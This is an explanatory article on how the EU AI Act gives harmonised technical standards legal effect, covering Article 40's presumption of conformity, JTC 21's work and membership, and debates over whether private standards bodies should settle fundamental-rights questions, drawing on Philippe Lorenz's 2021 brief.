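# Philippe Lorenz on harmonised standards and the EU AI Act

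## How the AI Act gives technical standards legal effect

Philippe Lorenz is a policy analyst who led the work on artificial intelligence and foreign policy at Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank now called interface. In *AI Standardization and Foreign Policy* (August 2021), he argued that technical standards would help shape the rules for AI and that European foreign ministries were absent from the bodies that write those standards. He based part of his case on Article 40 of the European Union's draft AI Act, which gave standards a legal role that remains in the final law.

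The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices and imposes only light duties, if any, on most AI systems. Its heaviest duties short of a ban fall on high-risk AI systems. These either have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or biometric identification, or are part of a product already regulated by EU laws listed in Annex I. Articles 8 to 15 set out general duties for high-risk systems, called the essential requirements, which include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They will bind Annex III systems from December 2027. These duties fall mainly on the provider, the company or public body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

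The essential requirements are deliberately general. Article 15, for instance, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure. EU product law has worked this way for decades, for products including toys, lifts and software. *AI standardisation*, a guidance page by the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the legislature sets protection objectives, while companies, researchers, public authorities and interest groups work out the technical details inside the standards organisations. The result is a harmonised standard, a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law.

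### From request to citation

The Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, which lists the standards it wants and sets a deadline. Article 40 obliges it to issue requests that cover all the essential requirements, and to consult the member states' AI Board and an advisory forum of stakeholders while preparing them. The first request under the AI Act dates from May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, accepted it. The request covers ten subjects. Eight correspond to essential requirements, from risk management to cybersecurity. The other two are the provider's quality management system and the conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the requirements before it goes on sale.

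CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN, set up a joint technical committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. JTC 21 drafts the standards. Experts from industry, academia and civil society join by applying through their national standards body. Each country can also run its own committee that follows the European one. In Germany, DIN and its electrotechnical counterpart DKE run a joint committee that coordinates the national contribution to JTC 21. The Commission sends officials to the meetings as "European Counsellors", who monitor whether the texts stay in line with the Act and point out quality problems early, but it does not draft the texts itself.

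JTC 21 could in principle avoid much of this work by adopting international standards, as agreements between the European and international organisations allow. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), explains why it can do so only to a limited extent. Existing international standards tend to help an organisation protect its own objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with risks to the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. The Commission gives the example of ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so the Commission asked for a new standard. When the JRC researchers wrote the brief, JTC 21 had 37 pieces of work under way or planned, and they expected a smaller set, mostly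 of European origin, to cover most of the requirements.

The JRC researchers insisted that a standard containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support a legal presumption, because a provider must be able to verify that it has complied. But they did not expect the standards to supply a number for every duty, so providers will still have to use a good deal of judgement. In their view, no committee could fix accuracy metrics and thresholds for all high-risk AI systems, so the standard should tell providers how to choose them, show that the choice suits the system's purpose and report the results. On human oversight, it should set out how to select, build and test the controls.

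Once JTC 21 has a mature draft, each national standards body collects comments in its own country and submits them with its vote. The committee then revises the text, and the national bodies normally vote again on the final version, with larger countries' votes counting for more. A company in Germany can register with DIN to read and comment on a draft.

A standard adopted by CEN and CENELEC has no effect under the Act until the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission must first review the substance of the standard, and it publishes the reference only if it finds that the text reflects the legal requirements. An annex to each cited standard maps its clauses to the requirements in the Act. The Journal prints only the reference, and national standards bodies usually sell the standard itself.

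### The presumption of conformity

A standard gains legal effect when it is cited. Under Article 40, a high-risk AI system that follows a cited standard "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the essential requirements (quoted from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act). This presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so a provider that follows a cited standard on logging gets no presumption on human oversight. The article also extends the presumption to general-purpose AI models, the large models that developers build into many products, but the 2023 request did not include the obligations for these models.

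The drafting of Article 40 leaves a gap for quality management standards. Article 40(1) grants the presumption of conformity for the essential requirements, but the duty to run a quality management system is in Article 17. Read literally, the Act would give no presumption on that duty to someone who follows a quality management standard. In 2026 the legislature added a subparagraph to Article 40(2) that mentions a presumption covering both the essential requirements and Article 17, but only to specify which further standards the Commission is to request.

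The presumption of conformity is valuable to a provider because, as the Commission describes it, public authorities then have to disprove conformity. Without a cited standard, the provider has to use its own documentation and tests to show that its reading of a phrase such as "appropriate level of accuracy" is good enough.

Standards remain voluntary. A provider may meet the essential requirements in another way if it can defend the result. Following a standard creates a presumption of conformity, but an authority can rebut it with evidence that the system falls short. Under Article 79 of the Act, a national authority that reports a non-compliant system to the Commission and the other member states can cite shortcomings in a harmonised standard as a cause. Article 82 lets an authority demand corrective measures for a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

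National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act. They inspect products and can order their correction or withdrawal. The Commission's AI Office has the same role for some systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same provider and those embedded in very large online platforms. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened that role. CEN, CENELEC and JTC 21 cannot inspect products or impose fines.

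Harmonised standards can still be called the backbone of enforcement in the sense that providers and authorities are likely to measure compliance against them. Without a standard, a provider deciding how much testing is enough would have to guess how an inspector will read the law. The inspector also needs something to check a long technical file against, and whoever departs from a standard that the Commission has cited carries the burden of proof. That providers and authorities will rely on standards is a forecast, and it depends on the standards being precise enough to measure against. If a standard mostly tells providers to choose and justify their own thresholds, inspectors will still have to judge the justification.

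### Two providers under Article 43

What a standard is worth in practice depends on the type of system, because Article 43 prescribes different conformity assessments for different uses.

McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's note on the Commission's draft guidelines, places software that screens job applicants' CVs in the employment category of Annex III, point 4. It adds that putting a human in the loop does not by itself change the classification. The European Commission classifies a system that evaluates candidates at an employment agency the same way, where its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see.

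The Act requires this company to assess its own compliance. Providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III follow an "internal control" procedure that involves no outside body, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, which reproduces the article as amended. The company checks its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the essential requirements, and confirms that its development process and its plans for monitoring the product after sale match that documentation. It then takes responsibility for compliance by drawing up an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years. It also affixes the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database.

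The company follows these steps to assess itself whether or not it has applied a harmonised standard, and whether or not one exists. If a market surveillance authority later reviews the file, a company that applied a cited standard starts with the presumption of conformity, while one that did not has to argue each point from its own evidence. The Commission can require assessment by outside bodies for this category by delegated act, after weighing how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether enough qualified bodies exist to do the work.

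The rules differ for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces at a distance, which come under point 1 of Annex III. A company that has applied harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place, may choose between internal control and assessment by an outside body, which the Act calls a notified body. The notified body examines both the quality management system and the technical documentation. The company must use a notified body if no harmonised standard or common specification is available, if it has not applied the standard or has applied only part of it, or if common specifications exist and it has not used them. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, this obligation covers the restricted part.

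The company can normally choose its notified body. But if the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution, the competent market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

Following the standard is voluntary for providers of biometric systems, but those that depart from it lose the option of assessing themselves. Until cited standards or common specifications are available, every provider of a biometric system covered by point 1 needs an assessment by an outside body. Neither restriction applies to the CV-screening company. Both examples rest on paragraphs of Article 43 that the Digital Omnibus on AI left unchanged.

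The Omnibus rewrote the paragraph on AI in regulated products. These systems go through the conformity assessment that the relevant product law requires. Some of those laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside check if it has applied harmonised standards for the product. Under the amended paragraph, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's essential requirements.

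### Common specifications as the fallback

Article 41 allows the Commission to write common specifications itself if suitable harmonised standards are not available. It must first have requested a standard, and either no organisation accepted the request, or the resulting standards missed the deadline, do not comply with the request, or insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns. The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a harmonised standard covering the same requirements, with none expected within a reasonable period. The Commission then consults the advisory forum and submits its draft to a committee of member-state representatives.

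Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. They are stricter in one respect, because Article 41 requires a provider that does not follow them to justify that its own technical solution is at least equivalent. They are also meant to be temporary, and the Commission must repeal them when it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements.

The conditions in Article 41 make it a weak tool for correcting a standard already in use. Once the Official Journal has published the standard's reference, the Commission cannot adopt its own specifications just because it later finds that the standard does not address fundamental rights well enough. It has a better opportunity to act during the review before publication, when it can withhold the reference.

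### Standards in the EU courts

Two rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union address the legal status of cited standards. One of them, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), arose from a dispute over crushed stone that had damaged a building in Dublin. The Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though a private organisation wrote it, and that the Court could therefore interpret it. It pointed to the Commission's control over the process and the legal effects of publishing the standard's reference. The Bundesnetzagentur describes the presumption as applying in liability cases as well as towards market surveillance authorities, but in *James Elliott*, under an older law on construction products, it did not bind the Irish court in deciding whether the stone was fit for sale under the contract.

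In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court annulled the Commission's refusal to give two non-profit organisations copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission had refused on copyright grounds, but the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure because people need to be able to learn what the law requires. The Court applied the EU's rules on access to documents, so the ruling supports requests to the Commission but does not oblige national standards bodies to give their catalogues away. The reasoning seems likely to apply to AI standards once the Commission has cited them, which would allow a rejected job applicant to ask the Commission for the standard that the CV-screening company applied.

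## What Lorenz argued in 2021, and how others judge the same delegation

Lorenz published his brief for European foreign ministries in August 2021, four months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. By then, CEN and CENELEC had created JTC 21 but had not officially launched it. The German Federal Foreign Office and the Mercator Foundation paid for the project, and an official in the ministry's policy planning unit advised on it for three years. The brief carries the usual disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of the funders. Lorenz drew on published strategies and standards programmes, expert interviews that a colleague conducted, and a workshop held in February 2021.

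In 2020 he had published a mapping paper for the same readers, *AI governance through political fora and standards developing organisations*. It covered political forums such as the UN and the OECD, where states mostly agree on non-binding principles, and standards organisations such as ISO, where companies work towards consensus on industry standards. Both discuss AI ethics, and he warned diplomats that attending only the political forums would not be enough to shape AI policy. He also conceded that standards organisations are hard for officials to enter, because some exclude them and others require technical and industry knowledge that diplomats may lack. The 2021 brief addresses how they can get in.

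By then the Commission had proposed Article 40, which Lorenz wrote "leaves the door wide open for AI standards" because companies that implement harmonised standards thereby "abide by" the provisions for high-risk systems. "Abide by" slightly overstates the draft, which granted only a presumption of conformity, and he quotes the correct wording in the next sentence. In an endnote, he makes a distinction that matters for the rest of his argument, that regulation often restricts what companies can do while standards prescribe how they do it.

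### The argument of the brief

Lorenz first argues that standards translate ethical principles into the design of AI systems. He points to the IEEE, an engineers' association that published two documents on AI ethics and then began writing standards on transparency, privacy and algorithmic bias. ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, had projects on bias and on the robustness of neural networks. A preparatory group at CEN and CENELEC had proposed seven themes for European standards, and Lorenz counts five of them, including accountability and safety, as part of the debate on AI and human rights. Standards could therefore carry the values of liberal democracies, or values those democracies would oppose.

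A list of projects shows that the committees had taken up ethical subjects, but not how far the resulting texts constrain a designer. Micklitz (2023) reviewed this work two years later for the European consumer groups ANEC and BEUC, in *The Role of Standards in Future EU Digital Policy Legislation*. ISO and the IEC had by then adopted 17 AI standards, mostly technical reports. Judging from the freely accessible parts, about half of each text, he found them useful for explaining the problems to non-lawyers but not concrete enough to certify a system against. The translation that Lorenz described had begun, but most of it remained to be done.

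Lorenz's second claim is that private companies are "in the driver's seat" at the standards organisations that do the translating. Their standardisation specialists do most of the work, alongside academics and the organisations' own staff, who broker the compromises. Civil society groups take part because so much of the subject is ethical, but their share is "diminishingly small". The brief gives no figures for this.

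Cost is part of his explanation. Working groups meet throughout the year and around the world, which favours large companies that treat standards as part of their corporate strategy. In an endnote, he cites Melanie Hart's estimate, from a December 2020 *Washington Post* article on American technology policy and China, that it costs about $300,000 a year for one engineer to work on proposals and attend meetings. This is one expert's estimate for full-time work on global technology standards, so it is a poor guide to the cost of following a single European text. A trade union representative in JTC 21 told Galvagna (2023), for the Ada Lovelace Institute discussion paper *Inclusive AI governance*, that each standard takes between two and ten hours a month. But the committee writes many standards at once, and an organisation that wanted to work on all those relevant to its mission would probably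 need more than one full-time expert.

The Commission expected suitable standards to exist by the time the Act applied. Lorenz remarked that this "could be years" and saw an advantage in that, because diplomats would have time to learn how European standardisation works. He was right about the pace. Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, a Luxembourg factsheet, dates JTC 21's standard on quality management under the Act to 2026.

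Economy ministries have traditionally handled standards, because standards were seen as a matter of product compatibility. Lorenz argued that this division of work between economy and foreign ministries no longer made sense. China was exporting its technical standards through the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme, and taking more chairs and secretariats in international committees. American companies had led standardisation in information technology for years. An annex to the brief compares four AI standardisation strategies and rates their international promotion as strong for the United States and China, medium for the EU and weak for Germany. Lorenz thought the European strategy had no foreign policy dimension.

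### What foreign ministries should do

Lorenz assumed that money would be short, so he advised ministries to concentrate first on standards for AI ethics, where human rights are at stake, and to add cybersecurity and trade later. He recommended that a ministry that could not take part should at least monitor the work. It could use its embassies, build contacts with national standards bodies, which know what other countries and companies want, or pay outside observers with the necessary technical knowledge.

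Lorenz advised ministries that wanted a seat to approach their national standards body. Public officials may already join national working groups, but few do, and most of those come from economy ministries. He also recommended that ministries give non-governmental organisations grants to follow a standard from beginning to end. For domestic coordination, he recommended interagency groups modelled on one that a US national commission had proposed to Congress earlier in 2021. Under that proposal, the group would have five full-time staff from the US standards institute NIST and one each from six other departments and agencies, including the State Department.

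These measures would give governments better information and involve more people, but they would not change the standards organisations' procedures or the legal effect of the standards they produce.

### Limited legitimacy and an industry-driven process

The brief is more critical of standards bodies than its recommendations suggest. Lorenz writes that technical standards "have only limited political legitimacy", because not all parts of society take part equally and the private sector dominates. In his view, sending more officials would not make up for this unless a constitutional body, such as a parliament, had formally nominated them. He also thinks international standards organisations cannot fill the gaps that political institutions leave, especially for AI, because states had not agreed on an international framework for it.

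Yet Lorenz also argues that standardisation "must remain an industry-driven, consensus-based, and bottom-up process", and that ministries should take care not to "over-legalize or over-politicize" the organisations that run it. Shortly afterwards, he calls standardisation highly political even when no policy makers take part.

The two positions are compatible if politicians settle the questions of value before the engineers start work. Some passages suggest this division of labour. Lorenz says that agreements between states on regulation can guide the private sector's work on standards, and he describes the diplomat's task as persuading companies to meet the ethics requirements in a regulation. The law would then state how much error or unequal treatment is tolerable, and the committee would work out how to measure it. The warning against politicising would make sense, because the committee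 would be the wrong place for a ministry to reopen the political question.

The draft Act did not meet that condition. It required an "appropriate" level of accuracy and an "acceptable" level of remaining risk without defining either word, so someone else had to decide what they meant. If the committee decides, a body that Lorenz considers short of legitimacy makes a political choice, and keeping the process industry-driven makes the problem worse. If the committee declines, the company that sells the system decides. The brief addresses neither outcome. Its exception for officials nominated by a parliament could have led to a reform proposal, but it does not appear in the recommendations.

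Part of the difficulty is that Lorenz generalises from international standardisation. The term "bottom-up" describes ISO fairly well but harmonised standards less well, since the Commission requests and reviews them. That process already includes political direction, so a call for more of it would hardly have broken its rules.

His warning is also tactical advice. He expected company experts to distrust diplomats, who arrive without a technical problem to solve, and he thought diplomats would get further by working alongside the experts than by imposing goals on them. This seems sensible as a way for a ministry to get heard, but it doesn't solve the problem of legitimacy.

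### Should private bodies settle questions of fundamental rights?

In 2021 nobody could know whether JTC 21 would try to define terms such as "appropriate". Galvagna asked people involved in the spring of 2022. The seven interviewees she names, five of them participants in JTC 21, reported that the committee's experts tended to avoid such decisions. Ansgar Koene of Ernst & Young, who led the working group on conformity assessment, said the experts "dance around" the accuracy requirement because they feel they have no right to define norms for society. The experts wrote procedures and documentation requirements instead, and expected public authorities to set the thresholds.

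James Davenport, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, illustrated the problem with software that shortlists job applicants. The shortlist could contain equal numbers of men and women, or it could reflect their proportions among the applicants. The program has to do one or the other, but no EU or British law specifies which. David Filip, who worked for Huawei's research centre in Ireland, thought technical committees could not settle trade-offs between rights. In his view, a committee can work out how to reduce the number of workers a machine kills, but not how much surveillance of workers is acceptable to prevent an injury.

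Galvagna concluded that the draft Act created a "regulatory gap". In older product laws, the legislature made the political decision itself, for example by setting a maximum noise level for motorboats in decibels. Neither the AI Act nor its standards seemed likely to set an acceptable level of risk to fundamental rights, so companies would decide. Her sample was small, the committee was new and the Commission had not yet finalised its request. But the Commission's own JRC took much the same view of accuracy thresholds in a 2024 brief.

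She shares Lorenz's wish to fund civil society and gives more detail on how to do it. The EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation reserves funding and a guaranteed role for groups that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses. She would add groups for other interests that the Act affects, such as privacy and education, widen grants for individual experts, and set up a central hub to support newcomers. Her interviews suggest that funding would bring only modest influence. The trade union representative commented on a 60-page standard and found his organisation's suggestions in a single footnote. Filip said that industry experts too are lucky if one to three of their lines survive, so the footnote is limited evidence of exclusion. The voting rules matter more, because civil society organisations have no vote in CEN and CENELEC, while national delegations, which consist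 almost entirely of people from industry, do.

Even well-funded participants would lack the authority to interpret fundamental rights, so Galvagna also proposed two options that rely on public institutions. The Commission could write common specifications after consulting more widely than the standards organisations do. Alternatively, the EU could create a benchmarking institute to answer the questions that JTC 21 avoids, including which thresholds are acceptable.

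Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, doubt that anyone should fix such thresholds in advance. They argue that whether a system violates a fundamental right depends on the context, and that a judge has to determine it. Their main example is fairness, which has many mathematical definitions that often cannot all hold at once. COMPAS, a program used in the United States to predict reoffending, penalised African Americans under one definition and was fair under another. Writing one definition into a standard would settle a question that lawmakers and courts normally decide.

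Even the way of summarising errors involves such a choice, as Gornet and Maxwell show using NIST's work on facial recognition. Suppose a system errs 1 per cent of the time for nine groups and 11 per cent for a tenth. Its average error rate across the groups is 2 per cent, the same as that of a system that errs 2 per cent of the time for every group. Comparing the best-served and worst-served groups would reveal the difference, but a small change in the test can completely alter the result.

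They propose limiting what standards contain. A standard may list the available metrics, describe how to calculate them, set out a risk management process and require disclosure of the results. It should never specify which definition of fairness applies to a given use, how much unfairness is tolerable, or how much accuracy to give up for more fairness. Regulators and judges would decide those questions case by case.

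This fits poorly with the presumption of conformity, because a provider could follow every step of such a standard, choose a poor threshold and still claim the presumption. Gornet and Maxwell recognise this problem. They expect harmonised standards always to aim at thresholds because of their legal effect, and so question whether fundamental rights are a suitable subject for them. They also report that in 2021, the year of Lorenz's brief, ANEC advised against using harmonised standards to define or apply fundamental rights.

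The disagreement with Galvagna depends on whether acceptable risk to a right can be stated in general terms. If it can, at least for a narrow use such as shortlisting job applicants, a public institute could state it and companies would know what risk is acceptable. Otherwise, companies will learn whether their choice was lawful only when a regulator or court examines it, and by then the software may have rejected many applicants. The case for letting judges decide is strong where rights conflict, but for routine uses with thousands of similar decisions, some advance guidance from a public body seems better than none, even if a court can later set it aside.

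Ho-Dac (2023), a professor of private law at Artois University in France, blamed the legal texts. The draft Act and the draft standardisation request both connected standards to fundamental rights, but neither explained what the connection meant or implied. She called this a "critical regulatory blind spot". If she is right, the committee's reluctance partly results from its instructions. The draft request did tell CEN and CENELEC to involve civil society and gather expertise on fundamental rights, but this only told them whom to consult.

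Micklitz makes a similar complaint about missing guidance, and adds that the standards organisations are poorly equipped to handle fundamental rights and reluctant to take them on. He expected JTC 21's working groups to consist largely of the people who had written the international AI standards and would find it hard to admit that those standards fell short of EU rights. But he assumes that there is no viable alternative to technical standards and that writing them requires the industry's expertise. His view is more accommodating than ANEC's own 2021 position, although ANEC commissioned the study, which presents his personal opinion.

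Micklitz would amend the 2012 regulation to give consumer organisations and other groups that represent the public the same status as CEN and CENELEC, with legal remedies to make sure that their views reach the final text. At present these groups are an add-on, "equipped with arguments only but no rights". Formal rights would address a weakness in Lorenz's proposal for grants. The groups that the EU already supports depend so heavily on its money that they might not survive without it, and a grant from a foreign ministry would create the same dependence. But equal status would not by itself give these groups a public mandate, because consumer associations, like manufacturers, are not elected.

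Defenders of the existing system say its legitimacy comes from its procedure. In *Generative AI and international standardization* (2025), Hallensleben, writing as chair of JTC 21, says that standards draw legitimacy from including all relevant stakeholders and from the principle of consensus, though he concedes that there are limits in practice. He had commented on Lorenz's brief before it appeared. Another defence rests on the Commission's powers. *European standardization in flux* (2026) describes formal and informal ways the Commission can influence both how standards organisations work and what they produce. Galvagna gives the example of a lift standard that the Commission refused to cite because it failed accessibility requirements. Part of it set a colour contrast for the buttons that was too low for visually impaired people. Officials can detect this kind of failure because contrast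 is measurable. They would find it much harder to reject a fairness standard for making the wrong trade-off when the law does not say what the right one is.

Lorenz is milder than these critics mainly in his recommendations. He proposes no limit on the content of standards, no public body to set thresholds and no new rights for civil society, and he would leave industry in charge. This is partly because he was writing for a foreign ministry, which can send an official or fund an organisation much more easily than it can rewrite EU standardisation law. His diagnosis is less mild. Hallensleben treats inclusion as a source of legitimacy, but Lorenz thought that including more groups would still not provide enough of it.

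Lorenz, whom interface now lists as a former team member, expressed these views in August 2021, when the AI Act was still a draft and the Commission had not yet issued its standardisation request. Later interviews showed JTC 21's experts avoiding the questions he had expected standards to resolve.

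## Who writes the standards

JTC 21 had not officially started work when Lorenz wrote that companies were in charge and that civil society's share was "diminishingly small". Checking his claims against the committee is harder than it should be because CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of its experts. A Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying asked the committee's secretariat for a list, received no answer and compiled its own.

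### Counting the experts

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) relies on what the experts disclose about themselves. Many of them discuss their committee work on LinkedIn and tag one another in posts. The researchers found 143 people who claimed to be involved in JTC 21 and sorted them by the kind of organisation they represented. Companies accounted for 54 and consultancies for 24, a combined 78 people (55 per cent). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks (16 per cent) and 13 from civil society (9 per cent). The remaining 29 fell into none of these groups.

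The quality of this sample is unknown. It leaves out experts who do not advertise their role, and consultants have a commercial reason to advertise theirs. A Euronews article, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025), refers to "the 143 members taking part", as if the sample were the full membership. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts above 200, and *European standardization in flux* cites a figure of more than 1,000. The larger figure may include people who follow the work only from national committees, but nobody has published an explanation of the difference.

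The Commission did not dispute the main finding at first. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. Thirteen months later, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, it cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission gave no breakdown or response rate, and the results are on an internal platform that outsiders cannot open. But a trade union representative chairs the task group, so it had no obvious motive to play down industry's presence.

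The two counts are closer than they look. Corporate Europe Observatory placed 65 of its 143 people outside companies and consultancies. It grouped consultancies with business, but a self-employed consultant could well have ticked "independent" in the questionnaire. If it had reclassified seven of the 24 consultants it counted, the business share would have fallen from 55 per cent to just under half. About half of the experts probably come from business, and whether the share is above or below half depends largely on how consultants are classified.

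The figures give less support to the group's stronger claim, that a few very large technology companies dominate. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, most of which had only one person on the list. About a quarter came from American corporations, which together had roughly as many people as civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each, as did Huawei, the only Chinese company found. Evidence that big technology companies dominate would therefore have to come from what happens in the meetings.

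### How companies gain influence

Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people active in AI standardisation, and several said companies gain an advantage by having employees in several national delegations. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, explained that a company can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. Dornier had seen an expert defend a comment from another country's expert who worked for the same company. Another participant, who asked not to be named, recalled people from seven countries voicing very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". Participants hear only a speaker's name and country, and consultants do not have to disclose their clients.

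Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standardisation for a long time, described a second advantage. Drafting often starts from an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on, say, testing for bias can submit it, and the discussion then starts from that text. The closer the final standard stays to the policy, the less the company has to change. A single well-prepared expert could achieve this, so counting experts would not reveal this advantage.

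These accounts come mostly from critics of the process, some of them anonymous. They describe how companies could steer a text, but not how much of any text companies wrote. Measuring that would require comparing successive drafts with the proposals behind them, but CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the organisations that cooperate in the work.

Gornet's doctoral research, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), provides evidence from outside the campaign. Gornet interviewed experts on JTC 21 and found that those from large companies tend to work in teams because their employers can pay for it. Academics and civil society experts struggle to find the time and money, and many are frustrated with the process. This supports Lorenz's explanation that cost keeps other groups out, though for JTC 21 the obstacle seems to be staff time more than travel.

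Corporate Europe Observatory says the standards are weak because big companies lobby for light ones that are hard to enforce. Gornet, like Galvagna before her, attributes their general wording to a wish to avoid difficult value judgements. She adds that technical specialists find the Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confusing while they are under pressure to deliver on time. She warns that the committee's "AI trustworthiness framework", which she regards as the main standard for compliance with the Act, may largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements. Both explanations may be true, but they call for different remedies. More seats for consumer groups would help against lobbying, but a committee that feels unqualified to decide how much bias is tolerable would probably still feel that way whoever sat on it.

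Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair, says its legitimacy rests on inclusion and consensus, but he told Corporate Europe Observatory that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit participants, even when the non-profits "mobilise everything they can". He added that global companies want European standards to stay close to international ones, and that many stakeholders prefer descriptions of best practice to enforceable requirements.

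His defence has some force. Working by consensus gives a small group more weight than it would have in a majority vote, because the others have to deal with a persistent objection. But someone who knows the draft well enough to see the problem has to be in the meeting to object. If the consumer expert is in another working group that day, the committee can reach consensus without noticing that anyone disagreed. Consensus therefore makes staffing matter more, and Hallensleben and Gornet both see the imbalance in staffing.

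### Civil society on the committee

Civil society is not absent from JTC 21. The European Commission reports that all four organisations with a guaranteed role under the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation follow the committee's work:

| Organisation | Represents | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|
| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in every working group and co-chairs the inclusiveness task group |
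| ETUC | Workers | Chairs the inclusiveness task group and joins technical discussions in several working groups |
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized companies | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ECOS | Environmental interests | Mainly monitors the work |

Other participants include 5Rights, which works on children's rights online; Equinet, a network of national equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit. The Commission says that societal organisations and civil society send clearly more experts to JTC 21 than to the committees for other product safety laws.

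SBS holds an important post because its working group is responsible for some of the main standards under the Act. But SBS represents businesses, so its position is a counterweight to multinationals rather than a gain for consumers or workers. ETUC and ANEC lead a group on participation. The group proposed measures after the 2025 questionnaire and publishes a newsletter on AI standardisation, but it does not write the requirements for AI systems.

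None of these organisations can vote on a standard, because only national standards bodies do. *European standardization in flux* describes a 2022 amendment to EU law that reserved decisions on standards requested by the Commission for representatives of national bodies. The Commission had complained that some multinationals had acquired more votes than the bodies representing all stakeholders, especially in ETSI, the telecommunications standards organisation. The amendment was aimed at corporate power, but it also means that the EU would have to change the law again before ANEC or ETUC could vote on an AI standard. Their experts can still try to influence a vote by joining a national delegation.

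Access is worse at the international level. European law gives the four organisations a right to join CEN and CENELEC committees, but ISO and IEC committees decide case by case whether to admit them, and some have refused ECOS, ETUC and SBS. This affects JTC 21 because about 20 AI standards that ISO and the IEC have published or are developing overlap with its work programme and are marked as contributing to harmonised standards. Much of the drafting of these standards happens before they reach JTC 21, in committees the four organisations have no right to join. Lorenz's account, which is based largely on international bodies, fits this part of the work best.

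Lorenz's remedy was for foreign ministries to give non-governmental organisations grants to follow a standard from start to finish. The EU already funds participation in a different way. In an average year the European Commission pays operating grants of €366,000 to ETUC, €833,000 to ECOS and €1.37 million to ANEC, and SBS has received project grants of €1.65 million. These sums cover all their standardisation work, from toys to machinery. Lorenz cited a cost of $300,000 a year for one full-time engineer, so ETUC's entire grant would pay for little more than one.

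A ministry's grant for a single standard would be most useful to a small specialist group outside the four recognised organisations. It would add to EU project grants and an expert funding scheme, StandICT.eu, which can already reach such groups. The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the 2012 regulation found that EU money offsets most of the four organisations' costs, but that they still have difficulty with long procedures, governance and a shortage of skills. Grants can pay for more hours of expert time, and perhaps for training, but they cannot change how the organisations are governed.

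### The Commission in the room

Orla Hennessy and Daniel Mügge, political scientists at the University of Amsterdam, question how far industry is left to write its own rules. In *European standardization in flux* they argue that the Commission has involved itself in AI standards to an exceptional degree, especially on fundamental rights. Once CEN and CENELEC have accepted a request, the Commission formally cannot interfere with their internal decisions or the content of a standard. But two JTC 21 participants they interviewed said that officials had commented on working groups' texts that did not match the Act.

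Hennessy and Mügge are cautious about this last point. Their ten interviews were off the record and the meetings are confidential, so their table of the EU's methods of control lists it as "not observed". The European Commission's account to the Ombudsman is consistent with close involvement, though. The Commission had seven officials registered as non-voting observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft harmonised standard and found problems with the level of detail in the requirements, how the standards fit together, and their structure and scope.

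An official without a vote still has considerable influence when explaining that a draft will not qualify for citation, because an uncited standard gives companies no presumption of conformity. But this influence is mostly the power to object. The Commission can say that a clause is too vague to verify, while the people with time to write a replacement are disproportionately company teams. One Commission policymaker told Hennessy and Mügge that knowledge of the substance, not political pressure, wins arguments in standard-setting. Lorenz gave diplomats similar advice, but all seven observers came from the Commission's digital department and none from the EU's diplomatic service.

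### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory took its findings to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside the Ombudsman's remit, so the July 2025 complaint (case 1974/2025/MIK) accused the Commission of failing to make the process transparent, inclusive and accountable.

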